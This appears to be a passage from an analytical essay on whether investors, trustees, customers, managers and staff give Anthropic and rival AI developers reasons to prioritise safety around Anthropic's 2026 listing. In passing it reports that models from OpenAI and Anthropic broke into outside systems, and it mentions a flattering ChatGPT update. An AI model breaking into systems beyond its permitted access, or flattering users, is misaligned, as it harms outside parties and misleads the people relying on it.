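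The worst risks may not affect share prices. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor can't avoid that loss by buying shares in a different company, so the risk gives a purely selfish investor no reason to prefer a careful AI developer.

### What shareholders and trustees can enforce

A share price influences a company's decisions only if its managers care about the price. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, Anthropic's structure insulates its leaders from market forces, and ordinary shareholders may have little practical influence. Unhappy shareholders can sell but can't outvote the founders on most matters. This lets the founders make costly safety decisions despite impatient investors, but also reckless decisions despite worried ones.

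The protection is incomplete because Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than it has in cash. The company raised $81 billion from its listing, according to the Associated Press. If it needs to sell more shares, a low share price will make raising money more expensive.

Investors might also have paid less for the shares because of the company's legal form, a possibility that Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised in June. The shares sold at $83 and fell into the $70s within days, but other AI shares were falling too, and no identical company with an ordinary legal form exists for comparison. The listed public benefit corporations that Ortutay names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller.

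Anthropic's legal form permits its directors to put safety before profit but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. They would probably still lose if the directors had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and had not acted irrationally. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

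The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), republished from The Wall Street Journal, describes it as an opaque body that can stop some of the company's decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examines the company's legal documents from before the listing. At the time, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant. The trust had chosen three directors and shareholders had chosen three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break ties, so the vacancy effectively gave him the deciding vote.

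The agreement that governs the trust is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic planned to give employees a special class of shares with votes on limited matters. Staff may therefore have a formal say in whether the trust keeps its power.

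The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is more than four times as long as Meta's was when Meta went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some people inside the company share this concern. Such disclosures help protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so their length is not evidence that Anthropic will give up profit.

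Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Five weeks after filing it, the company announced that it had slowed down alone, at least briefly. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may regard six weeks as too short to count. Europa Press reports that Amodei describes the new measures as individual experiments rather than permanent commitments. Shareholders and the public therefore have no promise to enforce if the company decides against another delay.

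### Do customers reward restraint?

Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. This deserves more weight than a survey answer because it reflects what people did. But the download was free, the dispute brought the company enormous publicity, and the chart does not show how many people kept using the app or paid for it.

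The refusal may have put off some business customers. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies have to disclose such risks, so the warning does not prove that any customers left. But the worry is reasonable, because a defence supplier might avoid Claude until the courts settle the dispute over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation.

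This case complicates CNAS's argument that businesses and governments demand safer AI because they avoid risk. They avoid risks to themselves, including political ones, so a cautious business could have stayed away from the company that had refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

*Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition can improve some kinds of safety. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, so its developer hurries to fix it. But customers have much less reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers, as Trout's distinction between customers and outsiders suggests.

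Surveys of business buyers mostly measure other things. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms, conducted in the first half of 2026. The leading measures of success were productivity, at 55%, and lower costs, at 51%. Futurum says buyers are giving more attention to reliability and security, but the two percentages don't show how much buyers would pay for either one.

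Sales in the third quarter of 2026 provide a rough test of whether safety incidents affect customers' choices, because both OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that summer that their models had broken into outside systems. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed relative to OpenAI's mainly because customers found its recent models less useful, although he also mentions concerns about how Fable retains their data. If he is right, usefulness mattered more to customers than the incidents did. But both leading companies had incidents, so customers who objected had no obvious alternative between the two.

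Companies could use their own records to settle whether safety incidents drive customers away. They could compare the cancellation rate among customers affected by an incident with the rate among similar customers who used a product it did not affect. If published, these figures would be much better evidence than surveys asking buyers whether they care about safety.

Some customers want fewer safeguards. Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that competition from open Chinese models, which will answer almost anything, might lead American companies to rethink their guardrails.

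Public opinion is also a poor guide to what people buy. CNAS cites a poll in which 57% of Americans said AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite. In Jennifer Zou's survey, most people who compared Claude with ChatGPT trusted Claude more, but many more respondents mainly used ChatGPT than Claude. People may want safer AI and still choose the assistant they already know, or think their own choice will make no difference.

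### What managers are rewarded for

The Futurum survey is more informative about managers than about safety. If a manager's project is judged by whether it raises productivity or cuts costs, a safety check that delays the project counts against the manager. That gives managers a reason to skip such checks, though it doesn't mean they do.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence from interviews with technology workers responsible for AI ethics. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their concerns were hard to quantify, while their colleagues had numerical targets. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, and people who raised problems took a personal risk.

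With the flattering ChatGPT update, for example, OpenAI could measure how often users came back, but its reviewers could say only that the model felt slightly off. However, the interviews cannot show how common this is. People whose job is to raise ethical problems may notice neglect that others miss, but they may also underestimate the reasons for going ahead.

A survey could measure how common it is for managers to skip safety checks, but they may not admit to it, especially where the law now requires them to follow a published safety policy. One solution is a list experiment. Researchers give half the managers four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four plus "I have approved an AI product before its safety checks were complete." Nobody reveals which statements are true. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of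 managers have probably approved such a product.

Protecting managers' privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. In an invented example with 500 managers in each half and a typical spread of answers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 18% to 42%. The sponsor also matters, because a company that sells AI oversight software gains from a finding that oversight is weak.

Such a survey would also mostly reach managers who buy or use AI, not those who release frontier models. Only a few dozen people decide whether to release those models, too few for an anonymous survey. Their staff are often the best witnesses to these decisions.

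### Staff who sign, stay or leave

Employees can see test results before anyone edits them for publication, and they know when managers wanted to launch. They may also know who objected and who overruled the objections. Outsiders usually see only the finished product and the company's account of how it was made.

More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the 2026 letter on slowing development. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so their request carries some weight. But the signatories were self-selected, so the letter can't show what a typical employee thinks. The letter is also about the pace of the whole industry and does not identify a launch in which revenue outweighed safety.

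Most of the signatories presumably kept building the technology they wanted to slow. The two positions can be consistent, because an engineer may expect the company to hire someone less careful if they resign, just as a company may expect its rivals to carry on if it slows down alone. This reasoning is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job.

Some staff resign over safety. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." By 2026 Anthropic faced similar criticism. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, where protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Several other prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, according to Nolan, and some argue that it has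 pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

The Center for AI Safety's coalition went further and declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The dispute is partly about money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without AI that helps build better AI. But someone could oppose research on such AI even if a charity did it.

Amodei replied to some of the criticism in the 30 November essay, admitting that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" but arguing that its record supported its strategy overall. He also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The 14-day waiting period responds to the critics' main concern, but they want a ban, and even Amodei's proposed law would require a much longer wait.

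The views of staff who leave can be unrepresentative of the whole workforce, and so can the views of those who stay. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 20 of them think it is reckless. Half of those 20 resign, as do 4 of the other 80 for unrelated reasons. Then 10 of the 14 who left (71%) think the company is reckless, compared with 10 of the 86 who stayed (12%) and 20% of the original group.

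Money affects what both current and former employees say. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms allowed it to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists revealed them. People who stay at Anthropic have a financial reason to hope that the critics are wrong, while those who gave up a lucrative job may want to believe that leaving was necessary.

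A specific accusation is therefore more useful as evidence than a general one. If a former employee says that managers cut a test from four weeks to one, the company's records can confirm or refute it, but a claim that the culture got worse can't be checked in the same way. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could also confidentially ask the same questions of everyone on a safety team, including people who would never sign a letter or resign.

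Staff can also use their power to protect growth. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then had no duty to maximise profit, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The dispute put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Money may not have been their main reason, because the board had barely explained its decision. Still, Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they removed directors over a safety dispute and most of the staff sided with Amodei.
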